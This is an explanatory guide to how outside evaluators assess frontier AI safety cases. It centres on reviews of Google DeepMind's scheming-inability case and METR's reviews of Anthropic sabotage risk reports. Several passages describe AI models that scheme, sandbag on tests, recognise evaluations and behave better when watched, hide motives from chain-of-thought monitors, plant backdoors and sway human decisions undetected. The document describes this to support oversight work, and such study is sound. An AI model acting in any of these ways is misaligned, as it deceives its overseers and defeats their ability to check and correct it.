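# Evaluating AI developers' safety cases and risk assessments when documentation is limited or absent

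## What safety cases, risk assessments and outside evaluators are

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator required them. More recently, some developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to write safety cases or less formal risk assessments before they train, use or release a model. An external evaluator is a person or group outside the developer, such as a government institute, a non-profit testing group, an accounting firm or a few academics, that judges the developer's models, documents or practices. These evaluators often work from incomplete documents, and sometimes have none.

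### Claim, argument, evidence

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells its inspectors to look for a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. ONR's *Safety cases* defines a claim as an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence. The evidence consists of the facts that support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

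Suppose an AI developer wants to offer a chatbot to anyone with a free account, and claims that it cannot give meaningful help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. Its argument is that making such a weapon always requires a few difficult laboratory steps, so a model that cannot help with those steps cannot help much overall. Its evidence is a set of scores on questions about laboratory protocols, plus a report from biologists who tried to get useful answers out of the model. The argument and the evidence can fail separately. The scores might be accurate but measure general knowledge of microbiology, in which case the argument fails even though the evidence is sound. Or the argument might hold, but the biologists gave up too early, making the model look less capable than it is.

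*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two components to the argument and the evidence: an objective, which defines "safe enough", and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's illustrative safety case, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope allows for some improvement in the model after release, such as through better prompting, and the developer must write a new safety case once the model has used up that allowance. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound. No test of a chatbot can directly measure a risk that small, so the case would have to rest almost entirely on the argument.

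A safety case starts from the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A reviewer can therefore reject one because of a gap in its reasoning, without showing that the model is dangerous.

### Can't, stopped, wouldn't

In the chatbot example, the developer makes an inability argument, claiming that the model could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of causing the harm but claims that safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even though it could. Buhl and colleagues take these types from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues, along with a fourth, deference, in which the developer relies on other AI systems' assessments that the model is safe.

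Outsiders can check some of these far better than others. Anyone with adequate access to a model can rerun a capability test or write a harder one. The weak point is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, because a poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Outsiders can also test safeguards by attacking them, but developers have a legitimate reason to hide how they work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, points out that detailed documentation of a safeguard can help somebody defeat it. An evaluator may therefore have to attack a safeguard without such documentation.

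Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can recognise tests and adjust to them, a possibility Buhl and colleagues take seriously. Better evidence would have to come from the model's internals or its training. Outsiders seldom see either, and Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even developers did not understand them mechanistically. They expected developers to rely on the inability argument at first, then lose it as models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. If they were right, safety cases will tend to become harder for outsiders to check as models become more dangerous.

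### Where the practice came from

British regulators developed the safety case, mostly in response to disasters. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces its use through six industries. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and revised it in 1965, introducing licences and a duty to produce a safety case. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha offshore oil platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each of their installations. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its main safety standard for equipment in 1996.

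Civil aviation uses safety cases for some purposes but not others. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, treats them as a way to win regulatory approval for a service or project. Certifying an aircraft does not require one, yet aircraft have extremely low accident rates, so there are other ways to achieve safety. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulating through safety cases works better than regulating without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it unsaid. Critics reply that this can become a box-ticking exercise, and the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft made that complaint at length.

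Wilkinson (2002), an official in Australia's offshore safety section, thought that most of the benefit of a safety case came from preparing it. In *Safety Cases*, he describes an operator who, while preparing one, discovered long runs of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. He also knew of well-run installations that had submitted poor safety cases, and of poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. Inspectors discovered this by comparing the document with the plant. Wilkinson's conditions for a working system therefore include a competent, independent regulator with the power to prohibit the activity. An AI developer that voluntarily writes a safety case may well learn something from the exercise, but its readers may have no way to check the document against the system it describes, as those inspectors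 could.

### Documents that resemble a safety case

AI developers produce several other documents about safety, and a reader can easily take one for another.

| Document | What the developer asserts in it | What it covers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | This system is safe enough for this use, for these reasons | One system in one setting | Whoever decides on release; reviewers; regulators |
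| Risk assessment | The model could cause harm in these ways, with roughly this likelihood | One model, or several at one date | The developer's managers; the public, when the developer publishes it as a "risk report" |
| Safety framework | We test for these risks and do this when a model reaches a threshold | All of the developer's frontier models | Staff; governments; the public |
| System card | We ran these tests and put these safeguards in place | One model, at its release | Customers; researchers; the public |

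The purpose of a safety case is to justify going ahead, whereas a good risk assessment may show that the risk is too high. In British defence practice, risk assessments feed into the safety case.

A safety framework is a standing policy, so proof that a developer followed it is not a safety case by itself. Buhl and colleagues stress that the developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below its thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way. System cards contain plenty of evidence, and Buhl and colleagues think they arguably make inability arguments already, but the reader usually has to supply the reasoning that connects the test results to the decision to release.

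A document's title is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. The British defence guidance, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case, which is the argument with its whole body of evidence, from the "Safety Case Report", which only summarises it. An evaluator who receives a thirty-page document titled "safety case" should find out which of the two it is. ONR sensibly advises its inspectors to judge the available information, wherever and however the operator presents it.

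### Three jobs for an external evaluator

One job for an evaluator is to criticise the developer's argument. The evaluator takes the safety case as written and asks whether the evidence supports the claims and the claims support the conclusion, as outside reviewers did with a safety case from Google DeepMind. This requires the document and some expertise, but perhaps not access to the model. Finding a serious flaw shows that the developer has not justified its conclusion, not that the model is unsafe. An evaluator who finds no flaw is still relying on the developer's account of the evidence.

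A more ambitious job is to assess the risk independently. The evaluator starts from the model and the possible harm, chooses and runs its own tests, and reaches its own estimate. It can do this even when the developer has written no safety case, but it needs much more access. The most extensive form is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents.

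Evaluators can also audit compliance, which means checking whether the developer did what its own rules require. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of this in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They prefer the word "review" because an audit typically involves more formal procedures and offers a higher level of assurance. They also distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risk. A company can comply perfectly with a weak framework, and can comply with a vague one almost whatever it does. For example, Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, which a company could comply with without consulting anyone. They note that if the wording is too vague or the information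 too limited, the reviewer may have to report that it cannot determine compliance.

These jobs require different skills. Homewood and colleagues rate specialist AI testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise and low on experience with compliance reviews. They rate the big accounting firms the other way round, and suggest pairing the two kinds of organization. They also warn that a reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient.

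The Frontier Model Forum divides the field by what an outsider contributes to the developer's own process:

- Confirmation examines how the developer carried out its assessment and whether the conclusions follow. The outsider may rerun tests, review the test methods, or trace the whole chain of reasoning from results to decision.
- Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, which the outsider chooses. Attempts to break the safeguards belong here.
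- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or labour that it lacks, for example biologists who design a test for its internal team.

Confirmation roughly corresponds to criticising the argument, but it also covers part of the compliance job, because the Forum includes checks on whether evaluations match the developer's internal requirements. Robustness testing supplies much of what an independent assessment needs. Supplementation matches none of the three jobs, and the Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests or adding capacity. When a developer writes that outside experts contributed to its risk assessment, readers therefore need to know which function those experts served. Experts who helped build a test have not checked it by doing so, and they are badly placed to check it afterwards.

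### Five states of documentation

An evaluator who asks for a safety case, or for a risk assessment, will find it in one of five states:

- Complete: the evaluator can read the whole document and the evidence behind it.
- Redacted: the developer has removed passages, but the structure survives and the evaluator can see where the gaps are.
- Summarised: the developer has written a shorter account for outsiders, who cannot see what it left out.
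- Refused: the document exists and the developer will not show it.
- Never written: nobody set the argument down.

How much of the documentation is available depends on who is asking. A board of directors may hold the complete safety case while an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement gets a redacted copy and the public gets a summary. Secrecy is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Sujan and colleagues report that safety cases are usually confidential even in the industries that have used them longest, and outside reviewers do sometimes leak or misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

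An outside evaluator who asks for a document and receives nothing, or perhaps a reply citing confidentiality, cannot tell whether the developer withheld it or never wrote it. A nuclear inspector can conclude more from a missing safety case, because a standard licence condition requires an adequate one for any operation that may affect safety. If the operator cannot produce it, the inspector knows that something is wrong. British defence staff have a procedure for equipment already in service without a safety case, which they can begin only because they know that none exists. They carry out a "safety appraisal" based on the likely hazards and on accident and defect records, and write up the result.

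When an AI developer is silent, an outsider often does not know whether it withheld a safety case or never wrote one. A withheld safety case may be a good one, and the developer might disclose it later, in response to another request or because a regulator or court requires it. If nobody wrote one, the developer may still have run many tests, but it went ahead without setting out why those tests were enough. Unless the developer confirms which is true, the evaluator can record only that it asked for a safety case and did not receive one.

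## How to review a safety case step by step

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a safety case review from start to finish. The reviewed case comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), in which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

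Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had backgrounds in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, and some had never worked on a safety case before. They had very little contact with the developer, Google DeepMind, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

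The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and examining safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, argument or piece of evidence. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, which is relevant when the reviewers criticize the case for departing from the method's conventions. Some of those criticisms point to real gaps in the reasoning, while others are mostly about format.

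Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. In this first reading, they found many of the problems that the later, structured work described in detail, and the reviewers with the most experience of AI and safety assurance found the most. A reviewer with a week instead of three months could still do this step. The team also started out trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases.

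### The argument, premise by premise

Two abilities matter in Google DeepMind's argument. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. The argument goes like this:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
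2. It would need that much stealth because ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm, and the company will oversee AI systems at least as well.
3. It would need situational awareness because experts agree that it would.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth, because it did worse than humans on tasks that stand in for real scheming.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the situational awareness, because it failed tasks designed to reveal it.
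6. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

The logic is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. Google DeepMind could therefore be wrong about one ability and still be right in its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues object to treating the lack of one ability as enough, and recommend that the developer show that the model lacks both. They point out that a model with stealth but no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt, and that a model with situational awareness but no stealth might talk employees into relaxing their oversight. But these examples are objections to the premise that harm requires both abilities, and a reviewer who accepts that premise has no reason to ask the developer to show that the model lacks both.

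A better reason to distrust the structure is that both judgements could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the situational awareness. If the two judgements could go wrong only for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong would be 4%, and the reader could be 96% confident in the conclusion. But a model could underperform on both sets of tasks, either deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or because the testers failed to elicit its abilities properly. In the extreme case, where any flaw that spoils one set of results also spoils the other, the reader's confidence stays at 80%. Google DeepMind listed sandbagging and poor elicitation as doubts about both sets of results.

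The argument also mixes two of the types that Buhl and colleagues distinguish. Google DeepMind presents it as an inability argument, but how much stealth a model needs depends on the quality of oversight, and an argument that relies on oversight is a control argument. If the oversight is weaker than Google DeepMind assumes, a model could cause harm with much less stealth, and showing that it falls short of the most skilled humans would prove little.

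### The decision and the exact claim

The structured review began with the purpose of the safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. The model card, a short public document about the model, cites the safety case and reports that an experimental version of the model had not reached an alert threshold. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers listed fourteen possible purposes, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard and heading off regulation.

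They then judged the case by the standard appropriate to a deployment decision, which affects how to read all their findings. If Phuong and colleagues only meant to show how such an argument might go, the lack of a published hazard log and of a numerical estimate of the remaining risk are minor shortcomings.

Google DeepMind's later use of this kind of argument makes the stricter standard look reasonable. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies it to a model that solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The company again called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, and Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm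 because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Whatever role the argument played in the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, by November 2025 the company was using it to discount a worrying result.

Its role has since become more formal. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its 17 April version, makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". The company deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's levels, because it should then lack the abilities that the harmful scenarios require. A model that reaches the tracked level gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk but does not need a safety case, which the framework requires only at its higher, "critical" levels. So Google DeepMind now relies on an inability argument as a matter of policy, without having to write it out as a safety case for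 each model.

Next, the reviewers compared the top-level claim with the rest of the paper. In the diagram, Google DeepMind claims that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the abstract, it calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, and throughout the text it specifies harm through scheming. The diagram also has a placeholder, "AI model X in deployment Y", where a specific model and deployment would go. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had made the broad claim on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned or scheming, but the evidence in the paper is about scheming.

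The paper also did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere Google DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. A reviewer cannot test a claim that severe harm will not happen without knowing what counts as severe harm. Barrett and colleagues therefore defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, a threshold based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale. This made the claim they reviewed partly their own, and Google DeepMind could reply that it meant something much worse.

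### The system and its setting

A claim that a system is safe also depends on what the system includes. Google DeepMind's argument mostly concerns a model with human overseers around it. In practice, a model runs inside other software, often called scaffolding, which assembles its prompts, stores its memories and connects it to tools. The paper did not describe such a system, so the reviewers wrote their own description. The system they described has eleven components, including the language model, the person who sets the task, the memory, the access controls, the safety monitors and the staff who respond to incidents.

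The reviewers exaggerate slightly when they say that the tests covered only this one component. By their own description, the situational awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux machine, with access to configuration files and sometimes its own code. But the tests were mostly single sessions, whereas a deployed model may keep a memory, search company documents and receive long prompts full of background. It might therefore be told facts about its situation that it could not discover in a test.

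The safety case was also vague about the setting. It covers "internal deployment", which might mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. The reviewers had to allow for the broader meaning. If only a few research teams were using the model, under tight permissions, some of the routes to harm described below would be closed.

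Finally, they asked how long the claim was supposed to hold. Google DeepMind extended it to "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable change in the models. The model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, and the company is actively working to produce some of them, since situational awareness makes a model more useful, as do the planning and creativity that underlie stealth. A developer in this position needs to say which test result or change in the model would invalidate the safety case.

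### Drawing up other routes to harm

The reviewers tested whether harm requires both abilities by brainstorming ways an internally deployed model could cause it, and they developed four of them. They had already read Google DeepMind's paper, so their list was not completely independent of it. They recommend that other reviewers work out their own list and then compare it with the developer's.

| Route to severe harm | Situational awareness | Stealth |
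|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens the company's safety systems, and a more capable successor exploits this | Probably necessary | Generally unnecessary, because humans cannot check so much AI-written code |
| Employees rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Necessary, but the setting may supply some of it | Necessary, but the setting may supply some of it |
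| An employee's mistake gives the model too much access | Helpful | Helpful |

In one example of an employee's mistake, an engineer lets a coding agent change settings on a system close to live services. The agent's changes are faulty, possibly just because it is incompetent, but they pass the automated checks and a colleague approves them. Under ordinary load they set off a chain of failures in Google Cloud, and payment processors, airlines and hospitals lose service.

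Such examples count against Google DeepMind's broad claim in the diagram, which has no exception for honest mistakes, but not against the narrower claim about scheming that the evidence addresses. A developer could answer them by rewording the diagram's top line.

The route on which a misaligned model causes harm directly is a more serious challenge, because it concerns scheming itself. The reviewers imagine a model that learns about its surroundings over many sessions, then combines file reads, configuration changes and other steps that each look innocent. They attribute this stealth to the surrounding software and not to the model. That seems only half right, because if the model has to choose a sequence of steps that no monitor will flag, it needs stealth to choose well. Still, the example shows that the same model may be stealthier with a memory and tools than it was in the test. The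 reviewers rated the plausibility of the direct routes from low to medium-high, but these ratings are a small team's judgements, not backed by incident data.

The reviewers also used the routes to decide how rigorous the evidence had to be. In car safety, engineers set the required rigour by asking how bad the harm would be, how exposed people are to it and how well somebody could control it once it starts. Here the harm was severe by definition, exposure might extend to Google's billions of users, and controllability was uncertain. The reviewers concluded that the case needed very rigorous evidence. Again, this applies to a case that supports a deployment decision.

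### Listing the defeaters

Two team members then checked every step of the argument. Each took one branch, and then they criticised each other's work. They ended up with twenty defeaters, each labelled with the claim it challenges. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false. Others, which philosophers call undercutting defeaters, are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Sandbagging is an undercutting defeater because, if the model deliberately underperformed, its poor scores are weak evidence about what it can do.

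Google DeepMind had already identified half of the twenty defeaters. It had acknowledged, for instance, that an AI system may act too fast for human overseers, that the company might skimp on oversight for economic reasons, and that its comparisons with humans rested on very few people. The number of defeaters is a poor measure of a safety case's quality, because a developer that admits its doubts gives reviewers a longer list to start from. Barrett and colleagues praise the paper for being unusually explicit but criticize Google DeepMind for listing these doubts without resolving them.

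The reviewers also checked whether each piece of evidence matched its label. Google DeepMind cited "expert consensus" that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, and named two sources. An essay by Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but does not determine how much. A paper by Ngo and colleagues also discusses alignment failures that require none. The sources show that situational awareness matters for safety, but not that experts agree on a minimum level. Google DeepMind needed a minimum level because its tests are supposed to show that the model falls below it.

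### Are accidents fair counter-examples?

The requirement for top human-level stealth depends on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Google DeepMind labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

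They then looked for counter-examples and found two incidents that caused large losses without any stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. At both companies, somebody had privileged access to live systems, and the ordinary controls failed.

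Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike's update qualifies. But both incidents were accidents, and an accident may not be able to refute a claim about a model that is trying to do harm.

There are good reasons to count accidents. As worded, the premise covers anything humans might cause, intentionally or not, so one severe accident is enough to refute it. The reviewers also understood the top-level claim to hold even for a model that was not scheming. Someone who approves a disastrous change because it looks harmless would presumably also approve it if a saboteur proposed it.

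An accident shows that a disastrous change can get through, but not that someone could get one through on purpose. Software companies make huge numbers of changes, and very few end in disaster. A saboteur has to find one of those few, and the search may leave traces that an honest mistake would not, such as failed attempts or queries that nobody in that job should be making. Some kinds of sabotage also take a long time. Knight Capital's orders did their damage in 45 minutes, but a model trying to corrupt a research programme might have to escape notice for months.

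The accidents therefore refute the premise as Google DeepMind wrote it, but not the weaker claim that ordinary oversight usually stops people who are trying to cause severe harm. The weaker claim does not help Google DeepMind much, because a moderately stealthy model might still succeed after enough attempts, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that an AI agent may get more opportunities than a person does.

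A better counter-example would be an employee of ordinary skill who deliberately caused severe harm. In an appendix, the reviewers mention the Société Générale affair, in which a trader hid unauthorised positions that cost the bank billions of euros. This shows that oversight can miss deliberate wrongdoing on this scale. However, the trader relied on concealment, which supports Google DeepMind's view that stealth matters. We can't tell whether his stealth was "top human-level", because the paper doesn't define that term either.

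### How far a test result should move a reader

Suppose a developer claims its model lacks some dangerous ability, and the model passes a safety test by not displaying that ability. A reviewer should ask how much more likely this result is if the claim is true than if it is false, because a result the claim would lead us to expect might be almost as likely if the claim were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio.

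For example, suppose the model would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, perhaps because the test covers only a narrow version of the ability. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. If the model passes, the reader multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. A reader who was 50% confident had odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 1.5 to 1, which is 60% confidence, a gain of only ten percentage points.

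Further tests help if they are independent. Three independent passes would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Eleven would raise that to nearly 99%. The difference matters because Google DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, and the reviewers judged that nine of them check essentially the same thing: whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. In one of these, according to Google DeepMind, the model's settings limit the length of its output, and it has to realise this and edit the settings before it can write a long enough answer. The reviewers estimated that about three of the eleven tests were truly distinct.

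Sandbagging weakens the evidence in a different way. Suppose a model that has the dangerous ability would deliberately hide it half the time, and would otherwise pass with probability 0.6 as before. Its overall chance of passing rises to 0.8, and a pass raises the reader's confidence from 50% to only 53%. Models can recognise tests in practice. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a later study of what the models are inclined to do, reports misbehaviour in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios. In some cases Gemini correctly recognised the scenario as an evaluation, and it typically behaved more safely when it did.

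Barrett and colleagues used this reasoning but declined to publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise calculation also would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tasks measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to deployment. They instead used five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. These grades describe how strongly the evidence supports a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true.

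| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the situational awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

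The grades are moderate for claims about how the model did on these tasks, and weak for the broad claims on which the safety case depends. Two of the five stealth tasks provided most of the evidence. In one, the model has to do something subversive and cover its tracks, and in the other it has to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. A model might do badly at a longer task, in which a customer support agent profits by breaking rules without being caught, just because it is bad at planning. It could also fail the situational awareness tasks because it lacks persistence or uses tools poorly.

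The reviewers are less consistent about the two remaining stealth tasks, treating the results as weak evidence for the claim that the model lacks stealth in one appendix and as weak evidence against it in another. Assigning likelihood ratios would have forced them to choose, since a ratio above 1 supports a claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The two people who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the resulting grades were not directly useful. They recommend it to reviewers who have time.

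### Building a counter-case

Twenty separate doubts do not make an argument. For that, the reviewers wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They wrote three, each aimed at a load-bearing part of the argument:

- Google DeepMind was not entitled to conclude so much from its tests. The reviewers give six reasons, any one of which would be enough if it were strong enough. For instance, a test that records what a model does cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and does not act on it.
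- It was not entitled to rely on human oversight. Copies of one model can all fail in the same way, and overseers get tired, or trust the machine too much. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.
- It was not entitled to rely on tests of the product alone. A case for deployment also needs evidence about the organisation, for example how it controls changes to the model and who has the authority to stop a release.

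CrowdStrike's outage reappears in the argument about the organisation, where it fits much better. It shows that a company can validate a product and then ruin it with a careless update, so it does not matter here that the update was an accident.

One criticism of the tests is that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a black box. If so, no developer could justify a high-stakes deployment with behavioural tests alone, however good the tests were. That may well be true, but Google DeepMind could not have fixed this by writing its case more carefully. It would have needed another kind of evidence, perhaps from the model's internals. The criticism that nine of the eleven tests are nearly the same is easier to act on, because the company could write more varied ones.

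Barrett and colleagues hoped that counter-cases would be a good way to start an exchange with a developer. As of October 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly, so it is unknown which objections the company accepts and which it could have answered with unpublished material.

### What to do with the doubts that remain

Few real safety cases will be free of doubts after a review. In Assurance 2.0, the developer may leave a doubt, or defeater, unresolved if it assesses the risk, tells the people who need to know and explains why the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind called its own defeaters important but still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that it had accepted the remaining risk, but they found no estimate of that risk or explanation of why it was acceptable, so they concluded that the case was incomplete.

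The reviewers skipped the method's final step, judging how confident one should be in the top-level claim, because they considered it of little use while the logic still had gaps. They therefore concluded that the case has important gaps as grounds for deployment, but did not estimate how likely Gemini 2.5 Pro is to cause severe harm. They added that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

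The reviewers spent a good part of the four person-months rebuilding what the paper left out, in particular the system description, the routes to harm and the level of rigour required. They think this was partly worthwhile, because it taught them things that reading someone else's analysis would not have. But they say that if a developer had been answering their questions, they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing material before going further.

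## What to do when the developer's case looks sound

Barrett and colleagues found enough gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case that they never had to decide how far to believe it. But sometimes the argument holds together, the tests look competent and the developer has been honest before, so further checking can start to feel like a formality.

International Standard on Auditing 200 (ISA 200) requires financial auditors to work with "professional scepticism", which means a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. Auditors need not disregard the past honesty of a company's managers, but even those who believe the managers are honest must obtain persuasive evidence. The same reasoning applies to safety cases, because an honest developer is unlikely to commit fraud but can still misconfigure a test, misread a result or be wrong about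 how it trained its own model.

British military aviation shows what can happen without such a rule. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

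Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but part of it came from before 1982, when engineers fitted the air-to-air refuelling system. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. A developer's record with its earlier models is likewise evidence about a new model only as far as the new model, its uses and its safeguards resemble the old ones.

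### Three reviews of Anthropic

Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three documents in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that a particular catastrophic risk was very low. The first two concern sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a backdoor in Anthropic's code for a future model to use. The third concerns the risk from automated research and development (R&D), which is that a model could do dangerous research by itself or greatly speed up AI development.

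The reviews, all by METR, are *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Document and date of review | Anthropic's claim | Non-public material METR saw | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage risk report, October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample data from alignment tests, evidence on the model's autonomy, answers in writing and in calls | Yes |
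| Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report, March 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes |
| Automated R&D section of the February 2026 Risk Report, May 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automated R&D | An internal review, the questions in a staff survey, some results of monitoring for faster AI progress, material from the previous review | Yes, but it found the evidence in the report inadequate |

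In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main doubt concerned the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and that monitors can read. Leaving a bad motive out of that reasoning may not be a complex task, and training might teach a model to do it. Training might also teach a model to recognise tests without mentioning them. Good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would then be less reassuring. METR still thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

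It therefore mattered how much Anthropic's training had rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone had lied. But METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up its computing between models, and by the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one employee about the company's written answers.

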